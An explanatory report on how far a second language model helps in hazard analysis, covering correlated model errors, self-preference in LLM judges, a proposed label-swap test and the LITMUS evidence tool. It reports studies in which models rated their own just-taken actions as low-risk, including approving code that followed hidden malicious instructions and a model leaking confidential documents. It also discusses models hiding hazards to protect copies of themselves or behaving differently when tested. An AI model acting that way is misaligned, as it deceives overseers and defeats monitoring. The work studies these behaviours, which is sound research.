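Goel and colleagues report that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. If this also holds for hazard analysis, more capable models will miss fewer hazards, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones the first missed.

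*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| A leaderboard on Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

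When two models both answered a question wrongly, they were more likely to choose the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues had accounted for the company. According to their regression for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Some of this increase may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that are both right would then appear to share an error. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. So a team cannot judge from the names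 of the suppliers how different two models are.

The 60% can't be used in the formula for joint misses because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. In a hazard analysis, however, two models can give different answers and still miss the same hazard, as when one writes about late deliveries, the other writes about weak passwords, and neither mentions the gas heater.

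Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 people's CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, which is closer to the judgement that a hazard analysis requires. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. However, both models' errors are measured against the same person's rating, so any peculiarity in that rating makes the models look more alike than they are.

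In a simulation with these ratings, each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Many of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement is not all error, but the result shows that using many models can add little coverage.

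If company names are a poor guide, how could a team choose models that fail differently? Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts repeatedly and compared the answers in two ways. One measure, semantic distance, captures differences in meaning. The other relies on a compression program, which shortens a file by exploiting its repeated patterns. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of a text *x*, and *xy* is two texts joined together, the distance between them is

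NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}

The distance between two texts is small when one helps the program compress the other. Two models would also look similar if they used the same characters equally often, so Tieman and Markou scrambled the texts, measured the distances again and removed the part that was due to character frequency. This left differences in how the models arrange their text.

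They then gave the models ten sets of test questions and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. Unlike Kim and colleagues' rate, this score also depends on how often both models are wrong. With capability and semantic distance held equal, pairs that differed more in the arrangement of their text shared fewer wrong answers (rank correlation −0.22, 95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation was negative on all ten sets. Semantic distance on its own predicted almost nothing (correlation −0.02), so two models can write about different things and still have much the same weaknesses.

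The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. The score for joint failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, while independent models would average 0. So even carefully chosen models would have some overlap in their failures.

### Programs that fail together

Software allows a more direct comparison with people, because programmers have written thousands of programs for the same tasks. Almeida and colleagues collected human-written programs for three tasks from a contest website, all written before language models were in routine use, and had 14 models write new ones. They then considered a system of two programs that fails only if both fail on the same input, just as a combined hazard list lacks a hazard only if both analysts miss it. The table shows how many times more often a single program fails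 than such a pair.

| Task, and how often a single program fails on average | Two human-written programs | Two model-written programs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 (lengths of number sequences), 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 10,000 |
| Prime factors of factorials, 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | 100,000 |
| Divisibility of factorials, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 100,000 |

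Almeida and colleagues conclude that the failures of model-written programs tend to be less correlated than those of human-written ones, particularly on the 3n+1 and divisibility tasks. The evidence for 3n+1 is clear. On divisibility, the result depends on the failure rate. Pairs of model-written programs did worse than human-written pairs at 1 in 100,000 but better at 1 in a million (657 times compared with 330). The low failure rates are also somewhat artificial, because Almeida and colleagues obtained them by discarding the programs that had failed the most tests. They warn that a single remaining type of fault can then dominate the result. A team can't filter hazard analyses this way, because it has no test that reveals which hazards are missing.

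Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one worked better than pairing two human-written or two model-written programs on two of the tasks, with factors of 6,342 for 3n+1 and 407 for divisibility. Littlewood and Miller described this situation. On 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs for 3n+1, the human-written programs failed about 43% of the time and those from commercial models about 2.5%. The factorisation task showed the opposite pattern. On nearly every input, the models' programs failed far more often than people's did. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models did not produce the exact output format the task required. A shared weakness can therefore be trivial, and people who don't share it would notice it at once.

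A team could try to get more varied results by running one model several times with more randomness. Almeida and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. More randomness made the models differ more from one another, and pairs of model-written programs gained most from each other at the highest setting on two of the tasks. But the benefit of adding a human-written program stayed the same, and the number of usable programs for the divisibility task fell from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest.

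Nogueira and colleagues tested whether model-written programs fail independently. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. If two programs independently fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average, or 1.2 if they fail 3 and 4 of 10 tests. On ordinary inputs, the number of shared failures averaged 2.0 standard deviations above this prediction, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, it averaged 3.4 above. This is worrying for hazard analysis, where the important cases are often unusual.

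The baseline assumes that all tests of a type are equally hard, so the excess over it may partly reflect hard tests rather than similar reasoning. The distinction hardly matters to a team that wants a complete list of hazards, because both lead different models to miss the same ones.

Nogueira and colleagues also let three or five programs vote on each answer. The share of fully correct results rose from 88% for a single program to 90% with three and 91% with five. Voting with five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt style made little difference. The best pair of models reached 97% with voting, but GPT-OSS, the stronger of the two, reached 98% alone.

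These results probably understate what a second model can add to a list of hazards, because a combined list needs only one model to find a hazard, while a vote needs a majority to be right. But the team has to read both models' false alarms.

The study included a manual inspection of about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two hazard lists could similarly look different but share an oversight. One model might list refunds to the wrong person and another might list refunds paid twice, while both overlook that the refund limit exists only as a sentence in the prompt.

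Nogueira and colleagues show that model-written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Almeida and colleagues find the same, but also find that human-written programs are sometimes worse in this respect. It would therefore be unfair to reject a second model because its misses are not independent of the first's, since a second engineer's misses might not be independent either.

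### What a second model adds in practice

Most of this evidence concerns test questions and code, so applying it to missed hazards is an inference. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, but an analyst has to identify hazards without such a list. An open task gives models more room to differ, but also more room to leave out the same thing. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, points to the latter, since on creative tasks, answers from different language models resembled each other much more than answers from different people did.

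Reviewing a text for errors is closer to hazard analysis. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 Korean texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song then compared reviews by Opus 4.6 in a fresh session with reviews by other models. With the same number of reviews, a mixed pair of models found more errors than Opus 4.6 alone.

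| Two reviews of the texts | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude Opus 4.6, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors. Claude had found 56 and GPT-5.4 had found 64, so if their misses had been independent, the pair would have missed about 54 (94/150 × 86/150 × 150). Adding the second model clearly helped, but less than it would have with independent misses.

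GPT-5.4 may also have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the 29 texts for which all the necessary reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3) could be chance, so Song does not claim to have separated the effect of a different model from that of a more capable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored slightly but not significantly lower than Claude as a reviewer. A team should therefore not choose a weak model just because it is different.

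The size of the gain is uncertain for other reasons too. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The table shows the highest result for each type of pair. A program matched findings to planted errors, partly by comparing them with Korean keywords. In the run behind these figures, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found and made the second model look more useful than it was.

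The planted errors included missing functions, which a reviewer can find only by noticing that something is absent. Claude found 19% of these, GPT-5.4 21%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17%, although all except Claude could see the original request in this comparison. The models found between 35% and 58% of the false statements of fact. A hazard left out of an analysis is also an absence, so models may well miss more of the same hazards than their overall scores suggest.

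The additional reviews also produced many apparent false positives. Fewer than a third of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real, unplanted defects. Reviewer models from other companies sometimes flagged features or tools as nonexistent. If the shop's agent runs on a recent model, an older analysing model might report the newer model's name as a mistake.

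### Four models and 21 principles

Of the comparisons here, only the one by Tetteh and colleagues uses actual hazard analyses. They had four models analyse their own slot-filling tool, then checked each analysis against the 21 principles on how an analysing model should work and counted how many it covered.

| Model | Principles covered (of 21) | Unsafe control actions listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 48 |
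| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 248 |
| All four combined | 17 | – |

Together, the four models covered no more principles than Sonnet 4 alone. If their misses had been independent, the probability of all four missing any given principle would have been 12/21 × 9/21 × 6/21 × 4/21, or about 1.3%. On average, they would then have all missed about 0.3 of the 21 principles, but they all missed four. Taken at face value, this result is close to the last row of the opening table, in which every analyst misses the same things.

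But the text patterns used for these counts could produce the same result even if the models had no shared blind spot. Sonnet 4 listed five times as many unsafe control actions as GPT-4o, which gave the patterns more chances to match. Some principles may also be nearly impossible to detect with patterns. Under one of them, the model should ask the engineer to review each section, which it could do without ever mentioning the principle in a hazard or a constraint. The method would then count every model as having missed that principle, however good its analysis was.

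The combined score also cannot show that a model contributed a new hazard, because a principle counts only once however many hazards relate to it. Tetteh and colleagues print the losses that four models listed for conventional machines. The main themes are the same in all the lists, as the paper points out, but some lists include losses that others miss. For a car's emergency brake, Sonnet 4 listed 13 losses and Llama 3.3 70B, the weaker model, listed 7, but only Llama's list includes a loss of data through a malfunction or cyber attack. For an infusion pump, only Sonnet 4 mentions that a contaminated fluid path could infect the patient.

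Adding a stronger model slightly increased the number of principles covered. Sonnet 4 covered 16 on its own, Claude Opus 4.8 covered 17, and together they covered 18. Sonnet 4's score varied by about one principle between repeated runs, so running it again might have added as much as Opus did.

A better comparison would match the hazards themselves, but that is difficult when two models describe the same hazard in different words. An early version of the tool matched entries by their identifiers, and it reported total disagreement even when two models differed only in the name they gave a controller. The current version removes common words such as "the", then divides the number of words that two entries share by the total number of distinct words across both. It accepts a match if the result is above 0.4. Tetteh and colleagues also tried comparing embeddings.

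| Part of the analysis | Matched by shared words | Matched by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% |
| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% |
| Controllers | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22.2% | 75.2% |
| Constraints | 15.7% | 58.4% |

The same pair of analyses can appear to share a fifth of their hazards when compared by words, or more than two thirds when compared by embeddings. Comparing words misses paraphrases. "The assistant refunds someone who is not the buyer" and "money goes to a person who did not place the order" have no important word in common. Embeddings can match entries that describe different hazards. "The layer allows the email" and "the layer blocks the email" are close in meaning but describe opposite errors. If the shop merged such entries automatically, it could lose a hazard that one of its models had found. Tetteh and colleagues treat the embedding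 figures as an upper bound on the overlap.

The match rate also depends on the length of the lists, because the tool divides the number of matches by the length of the longer list. If one model lists 48 unsafe control actions and another lists 248, the rate cannot exceed 19%, even if every entry on the shorter list has a match. The number of correct hazards the second model adds is more useful to the shop, but somebody has to read the unmatched entries to count them.

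### A gap shared with the target system

An analysing model can miss the same hazard as the system it analyses, not just the same hazard as another analysing model. Suppose the shop's agent runs on Claude and does not connect a smell of eggs with a gas leak. If Claude also writes the hazard analysis and misses the connection, the analysis will omit a situation that the agent handles badly.

The formula for mixed pairs applies here too. Let *f* be the chance that the agent mishandles a given situation and *q* the chance that the analysing model fails to list it. The average chance that the agent fails without a warning from the analysis is

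E[*fq*] = E[*f*] E[*q*] + Cov(*f*, *q*)

An agent might mishandle 10% of situations, and the analysis might omit 20%. If the omissions are unrelated to the agent's errors, the agent fails without warning in 2% of situations. If the analysis omits every situation that the agent mishandles, the agent fails without warning in 10%, even though the analysis still covers 80% of situations.

A model used both as the agent and to analyse the agent's hazards will not necessarily miss the same hazards in both jobs. The agent has to recognise a gas leak in the middle of a conversation about a refund, whereas the analysing model is explicitly asked what could go wrong. The same model might easily list the smell of eggs as a sign of a leak in its analysis but overlook it in a chat.

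The remedies for the two concerns also differ. If the shop replaces Claude with GPT-5.4 as its analysing model, the analyst and the agent are no longer the same model, but the shop still relies on one model's list of hazards. Using both models for the analysis adds any hazards that GPT-5.4 finds and Claude misses. Neither change helps with hazards that both models miss. To find those, the shop needs another kind of source, such as incident records or people who know the product.

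None of the studies above measured the overlap between an analysing model and its target. Song's experiment comes close, because Claude reviewed texts that Claude had written. But Claude had been instructed to plant the errors in those texts, so they were not mistakes it had made without noticing.

The shop could run its own small test by building one version of its agent on Claude and another on GPT-5.4. Each model would analyse both versions before any trial conversations took place. The shop would then collect both agents' failures in those conversations and count how many each analysis had listed. Suppose Claude had listed 60% of the failures of the agent built on Claude and 80% of the other agent's, while GPT-5.4 had listed 70% of each. That would suggest that Claude shares a gap with the agent built on it, because GPT-5.4's results rule out the simpler explanation that this agent's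 failures were harder to foresee. The failures that neither model had listed would show which gaps the two models share when analysing hazards. The people who compare the failures with the lists should not know which model wrote which list. A language model should not make the comparison alone, since it might be biased in favour of lists written by the same model or a similar one.

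## Whether a model is lenient towards its own kind

A lenient model would list a hazard for a rival's product but omit it or play it down when the product runs on the same model or a closely related one, whereas a model with a blind spot misses the hazard in any system it analyses. Suppose Claude analyses the shop's agent and never mentions that the agent could email one customer's order details to another. If Claude reliably lists this hazard once the description says that the agent runs on GPT-5.4, Claude was already able to find it. A better description can fix a blind spot but probably won't stop a model from being lenient.

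Most of the evidence comes from research on *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. AI companies care about it because they often use one language model to judge what others have written.

### When a judge is right to choose itself

A model that prefers its own answers may simply give better answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each model then judged which of two answers was better, and one of the two was sometimes its own. When DeepSeek-V3 judged a pair that included its own answer, it chose that answer 73% of the time. By the answer key, it should have done so 66% of the time, only 7 percentage points less. The weaker models chose their own answers less often than the answer key justified.

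The cases that reveal bias are therefore those where the judge's own answer is worse. Without an answer key, researchers need another way to identify the worse answer. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) checked a judge's choices between news summaries against the majority vote of three models from other companies, although those three could make the same mistake.

A judge may also be generous to everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, correct for this with a ratio. Let *O*(*J*, *G*) be the share of model *G*'s failures that judge *J* wrongly passes. Then

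*R*(*J*) = *O*(*J*, *J*) / (average of *O*(*J*, *G*) over all models *G* from other families)

A judge that passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of failures by models from other families has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Replacing the judge's pass rate for its own failures with its average pass rate for failures by other models in its family gives a ratio for the family. This matters to the shop if its agent runs on a different version of Claude from the one analysing it.

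### Marking against a checklist

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models produce answers and then had each model judge all the answers against rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. The first set of tasks contained prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas, and the second contained 177 programming problems. In both, a program could check whether an answer met each criterion. The third set contained 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. It had no answer key, so the reference was a majority vote of five of the judges. The table shows the largest judge from each family, plus OpenAI's open model.

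| Judge | Programming, own outputs | Programming, same family | Medical conversations, own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

Eight of the 12 judges clearly favoured their own programs. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less dramatic than it sounds, because 97% of its verdicts on the programs were correct. A judge that passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have the same ratio. With the simple instructions, only two judges showed an effect that chance could not easily explain. On the medical conversations, six judges were clearly more lenient towards themselves, but four were clearly harsher. Because the effect varied by judge and task, a team would need to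 know how its own judge behaves on its own task.

In the medical conversations, some criteria described a fault, and a judge was lenient if it missed that fault in an answer. Self-preference was stronger for these criteria than for those describing something desirable. It was also stronger for criteria about when to send a patient to emergency care, a question similar to whether the shop's agent should pass on a report of a gas smell. Hazard analysis consists almost entirely of looking for faults, so this is a reason to worry, even though the reference verdicts came from models.

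### Disguising the author

If a judge favours its own answers because it recognises them, disguising them should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tested this by replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers and chose their own wrong answers less often. The same change had much less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, so a loss of quality caused by the synonyms cannot explain most of the improvement.

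Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. With the styles matched, the judge apparently chose the answer that fit its own conclusion. This is closer to a blind spot than to leniency, because the judge would make the same mistake about any answer with that conclusion, whoever wrote it. Disguising the author of a hazard analysis could therefore remove some favouritism, but a second model would still be needed to challenge conclusions that the judge and the author share.

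Pombal and colleagues also asked nine judges whether each output was their own. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. Recognition may cause leniency, but a judge might also identify a program as its own because it considers the program good. The synonym experiment is better evidence of a causal link because Mahbub and Feng changed the text themselves.

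### How much of the effect is uncertainty

The usual test is flawed because it uses only questions that the judge itself answered badly. The judge may not know which answer to these questions is right, and if it guesses, it will pick its own answer about half the time even without favouritism.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They kept the question and the better answer, but replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

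excess = *P*(judge chooses its own bad answer) − *P*(judge chooses another model's bad answer)

On a set of maths problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of winning, 20.0 percentage points more than the 34.1% it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B did not favour itself, giving its own wrong answers 21.4% and other models' 25.2%.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons. They conclude that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control, and about half of the results remained statistically significant.

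The 10.4% average covers large differences between judges and tasks. Averaging the relative changes for 50 of the 54 printed combinations of model and task, leaving out news summaries, gives the same figure. In about a third of those 50, the judge favoured its own bad answers less than other models', and these negative values offset some of the positive ones. In the 28 combinations where a significant excess remained, it averaged about 25% of the original effect, and in two it was more than half. Selecting the significant results inflates this average, so 25% is too high for a typical judge. But a particular judge could be much more biased than 10.4% suggests, especially if it is a capable model, since the larger models tended to keep more of the effect.

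The judges in that study were also older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Pombal and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-5 on the medical conversations, counting only criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to overlook the failure in its own answer (95% interval 1.32 to 1.62). Accounting for the objection therefore makes the effect much smaller but does not remove it.

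### What the judge believes about the author

Claude cannot recognise the shop's agent by its style, because the agent is not a text that Claude wrote. Claude would have to learn from the description that the agent runs on Claude. It is therefore more relevant to ask whether that information alone changes a judgement.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task without any differences in style. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences, and then all ten rated the resulting sets on a scale from 1 to 7. When the judges did not know who had chosen a set, their self-preference was practically zero (0.003 points). This figure is adjusted for the sets' quality and each judge's strictness, and excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

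Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a set was their own or came from another language model, regardless of its actual source. A set scored 0.43 points higher when the judge was told it had chosen the set itself. The set's actual source made no measurable difference. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets described as its own, whereas GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets described as another model's.

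When the experiment was repeated with research proposals, the label "own" raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. Judging feasibility means considering what could go wrong with a plan, so the same label won't necessarily make a model list fewer hazards.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) come closer to hazard analysis, because they asked ten models to rate how risky or correct an action was. The models rated actions both in a new conversation, where the user's message presented the action, and in the conversation where the model had just taken it. Models often rated the same action as less risky when they had just taken it. In one coding test, they became five times as likely to approve a program change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes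 rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 after leaking them itself.

Simply stating who had taken the action had little effect, usually less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5% of the range. The 0.43 points that Chae and colleagues found are about 7% of the range of their scale, so both results fit a small effect of labels. The effect was large when the model had produced the action earlier in the conversation. In the coding tests, it was much weaker or absent when another model had written the code.

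For the shop, leniency is probably the greatest risk when a product team has an AI coding tool write its agent's permission layer and then asks in the same session what could go wrong. The team could easily paste the design into a new conversation instead. It could also leave out which model the agent runs on. This would probably not weaken the analysis much, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models have little knowledge of their own particular weaknesses.

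Reminding a model to be fair is not enough. When Barzdukas and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, the reminder corrected none of the biased choices. Changing the model's internal activations corrected up to 97% of them but also overturned many correct choices, and a team that rents access to its model cannot use this method.

### Why marking answers differs from analysing a system

When grading answers, a lenient model gives scores that are too high. A model analysing hazards has to come up with them itself, so its leniency could show up as a missing hazard, which looks exactly like one it failed to notice. The effect could well be weaker or absent in hazard analysis, because a model's own answer is more closely related to it than, for example, a shop's agent built on a model from the same family.

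Two studies compared a model's safety verdicts on replies from itself or a related model with an unrelated model's verdicts, but neither establishes whether models are lenient towards their own kind. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three models judged replies, including their own, to attempts to make the replying model misbehave. Because it covered only 15 conversations, *ADVERSA* leaves the direction of any bias an open question. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite classify replies from AI counsellors as harmful or not. The two judges agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's replies and 62% of Gemini 2.5's, which the paper takes as a sign that neither favours its own family. But if each judge were equally lenient towards its own family, that could lower both figures by the same amount, so their similarity doesn't rule out leniency.

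A published experiment that changes only whose model a hazard analysis is about is hard to find. It would not be difficult to run.

### A label-swap test

The test would give an analysing model four versions of the same description of the shop's agent. One would say that the agent runs on a model from the analysing model's own family, one that it runs on a rival's model, and one that it is conventional software. Comparing these with a fourth, unlabelled version would show whether a difference comes from leniency towards the model's own family or harshness towards rivals. Before the test, safety engineers would agree on, say, 20 hazards that follow from the description whatever the agent runs on, such as a refund to the wrong person or a blocked recall notice. The main result would be the number of these hazards that the model lists for each version.

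Company names bring their own reputations into the result. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the score of Claude's texts fell from 60% to about 18% when the label said that Gemini had written them. The remedy is to use at least two analysing models and swap the labels for both. These are invented results:

| Analysing model | Hazards found when the label says Claude | Hazards found when the label says GPT |
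|---|---|---|
| Claude | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| GPT | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Claude finds three fewer hazards under its own label and GPT finds one fewer, so the estimate of leniency is the average, two hazards. If both models also trust Claude a little more because of its reputation, this widens Claude's gap and narrows GPT's by the same amount, which leaves the average unchanged.

Results vary between runs, so one analysis per cell is not enough. If the hazard count has a standard deviation of 2 between runs, about 32 runs per cell would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one hazard. That makes 128 analyses for one product, and the test should cover several products. GPT-4o's part in the trail app analysis cost less than $2, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

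The comparison with conventional software is harder to interpret. An ordinary program does not follow instructions hidden in an email, so a model should list fewer hazards of that kind for it. The count should therefore include only hazards that apply to both. A difference might also reflect a general distrust of AI. According to *The human-authorship halo* (2025), language models judging literary texts favoured those labelled as human-written over those labelled as AI-written by 25.8 percentage points. A model that lists more hazards for any AI than for ordinary software could still be lenient towards its own family, so the rival's label remains the better comparison.

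If a lenient model leaves out the milder hazards, the average severity of the rest goes up, and the model looks stricter than it is. The testers should therefore measure severity separately, by giving the model all 20 hazards under every label and asking it to rate the severity of each.

The testers should also check that the model knows which family it belongs to. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), some models do not know this when developers access them through an API, so the researchers could tell them either their true identity or a false one. The testers could likewise change which model the analysing model is told it is, while keeping the description the same. Given the results of Khullar and colleagues, the test should also include a condition in which the model designs the agent and then analyses it, once in the same conversation and once in a new one.

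### Deliberate omission

Some researchers argue that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might deliberately hide hazards to protect copies of itself. None of the studies above observed this in a hazard analysis. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when the prompt says that their verdicts could lead to a model's retraining or decommissioning. In one reported result, the share of correct answers that a judge called unsafe fell by 2.7 percentage points. It fell just as much under a third prompt that should have made the judge stricter, so the fall does not look strategic. Khullar and colleagues consider it unlikely that their lenient models were scheming, and warn that such leniency may not be decisive evidence of scheming. The label-swap test could not identify a motive either, and a model that recognised the test could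 behave differently in it.

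## Checking the analysis with published evidence, fixed rules and human reviewers

Using a second model or hiding the supplier's name does little to catch hazards that every model misses. A team can also check the analysis without relying on a model, by looking for published evidence, running fixed rules over the text, or asking people to review it.

### How LITMUS looks for evidence

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from IBM Research that searches for evidence that a catalogued risk applies to a particular product. The tool uses the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 kinds. Suppose the shop wants to know whether one of these, "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", is a risk of its chat assistant.

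1. LITMUS joins the risk and the description into one claim, for example that fraud is a risk in a chat assistant that answers product questions and issues refunds.
2. A language model (Llama 3.3 70B) splits the claim into parts. One part might be that fraud is a risk in answering product questions, and another that fraud is a risk in issuing refunds.
3. The tool searches Google for each part and collects passages from papers, standards, policy documents and industry articles.
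4. It works out whether each passage supports or contradicts the part, and from this estimates the probability that the part is true. A part counts as supported if it is more likely to be true than false.
5. The score is the share of parts with support. LITMUS accepts the risk if the score is above 0.5 and otherwise rejects it.

The result is a "risk card" that lists the evidence, so a person can follow the links. Checking one kind of risk takes two to three minutes on a laptop, and checking all 24 takes about an hour.

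LITMUS takes its score from FactReasoner, a method for checking the facts in a long answer. The share of true statements is a sensible measure for an answer, but a single dangerous function is enough for a product to cause harm. If the evidence supports only the part about refunds, the score is exactly 0.5 and LITMUS rejects fraud as a risk of the whole assistant. If the description also mentions opening hours, the score may drop to 0.33, although the refunds are as risky as before. The shop would do better to keep a risk if any part has support, even if this leads to more false alarms.

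### A test with 320 cases

Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on 320 pairs of a use and a risk. They took 200 from the AI Incident Database and had a language model rewrite each incident as a neutral description of the product, as if nothing had gone wrong yet. The database has no examples of risks that do not apply, so they had ChatGPT write the other 120, five harmless uses for each of the 24 kinds of risk.

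The researchers compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, which answered without searching. Both systems judged every pair twice, using one prompt with the claim that the risk applied and another with the claim that it did not.

| Prompt | System | Real risks missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the risk | GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 32 |
| Claims the risk | LITMUS | 4 | 33 |
| Denies the risk | GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 55 |
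| Denies the risk | LITMUS | 23 | 11 |

When the prompt claimed that the risk existed, searching for evidence did not make the verdicts more accurate. LITMUS had an F1 score of 0.91 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.92. F1 combines the share of accepted risks that are real with the share of real risks that the system accepts. A program that accepted every risk would score 0.77, because 200 of the 320 risks are real.

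When the prompt denied the risk, GPT-OSS-120B raised five times as many false alarms as LITMUS. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-120B is biased towards finding risks and that LITMUS is not sensitive to the prompt's wording. Their counts support the first conclusion but not the second. LITMUS accepted 229 risks when the prompt claimed them and 188 when it denied them, a drop of 41. GPT-OSS-120B went from 231 to 255, a rise of 24. LITMUS made about the same number of errors with both prompts (37 and 34), but far more of them were missed risks when the prompt denied the risk. The paper also reports LITMUS's accuracy with that prompt as 0.94, but the counts give 0.89.

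With the denying prompt, LITMUS raised 44 fewer false alarms than GPT-OSS-120B but missed 23 more real risks. It is therefore the worse choice on these cases if a missed risk is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm (44/23 ≈ 1.9). That is usually true in hazard analysis, because a reviewer can delete a false alarm in a minute, but a missed hazard may go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt.

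The main advantage of LITMUS is that its sources exist, because it takes its links from search results instead of generating them. When Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, only 25 had the title of a real paper, and only 14 of those also had the right author, year, venue and link.

A real source can still be poor evidence. For a system that understands spoken commands in a car, LITMUS found 14 passages on unfair discrimination and gave each a probability of 90%. One came from a relevant study of bias in speech recognition. Most of the others were about self-driving cars or bias in AI generally, and they included a Forbes article and a software company's guide. LITMUS does not rate the credibility of its sources. A team can replace the web search with a fixed library of vetted papers. This also makes the results repeatable, but the library will lag behind new developments.

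General statements about AI can also lead LITMUS to accept doubtful risks. For a system that analyses data to manage a fleet of vehicles, it accepted exposure to toxic content as a risk, with a probability of 0.98. The only support in the source was a statement that training data from public websites probably contains toxic content, which is true of many AI products and has little to do with planning routes.

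### Why LITMUS rejected the Zillow risk

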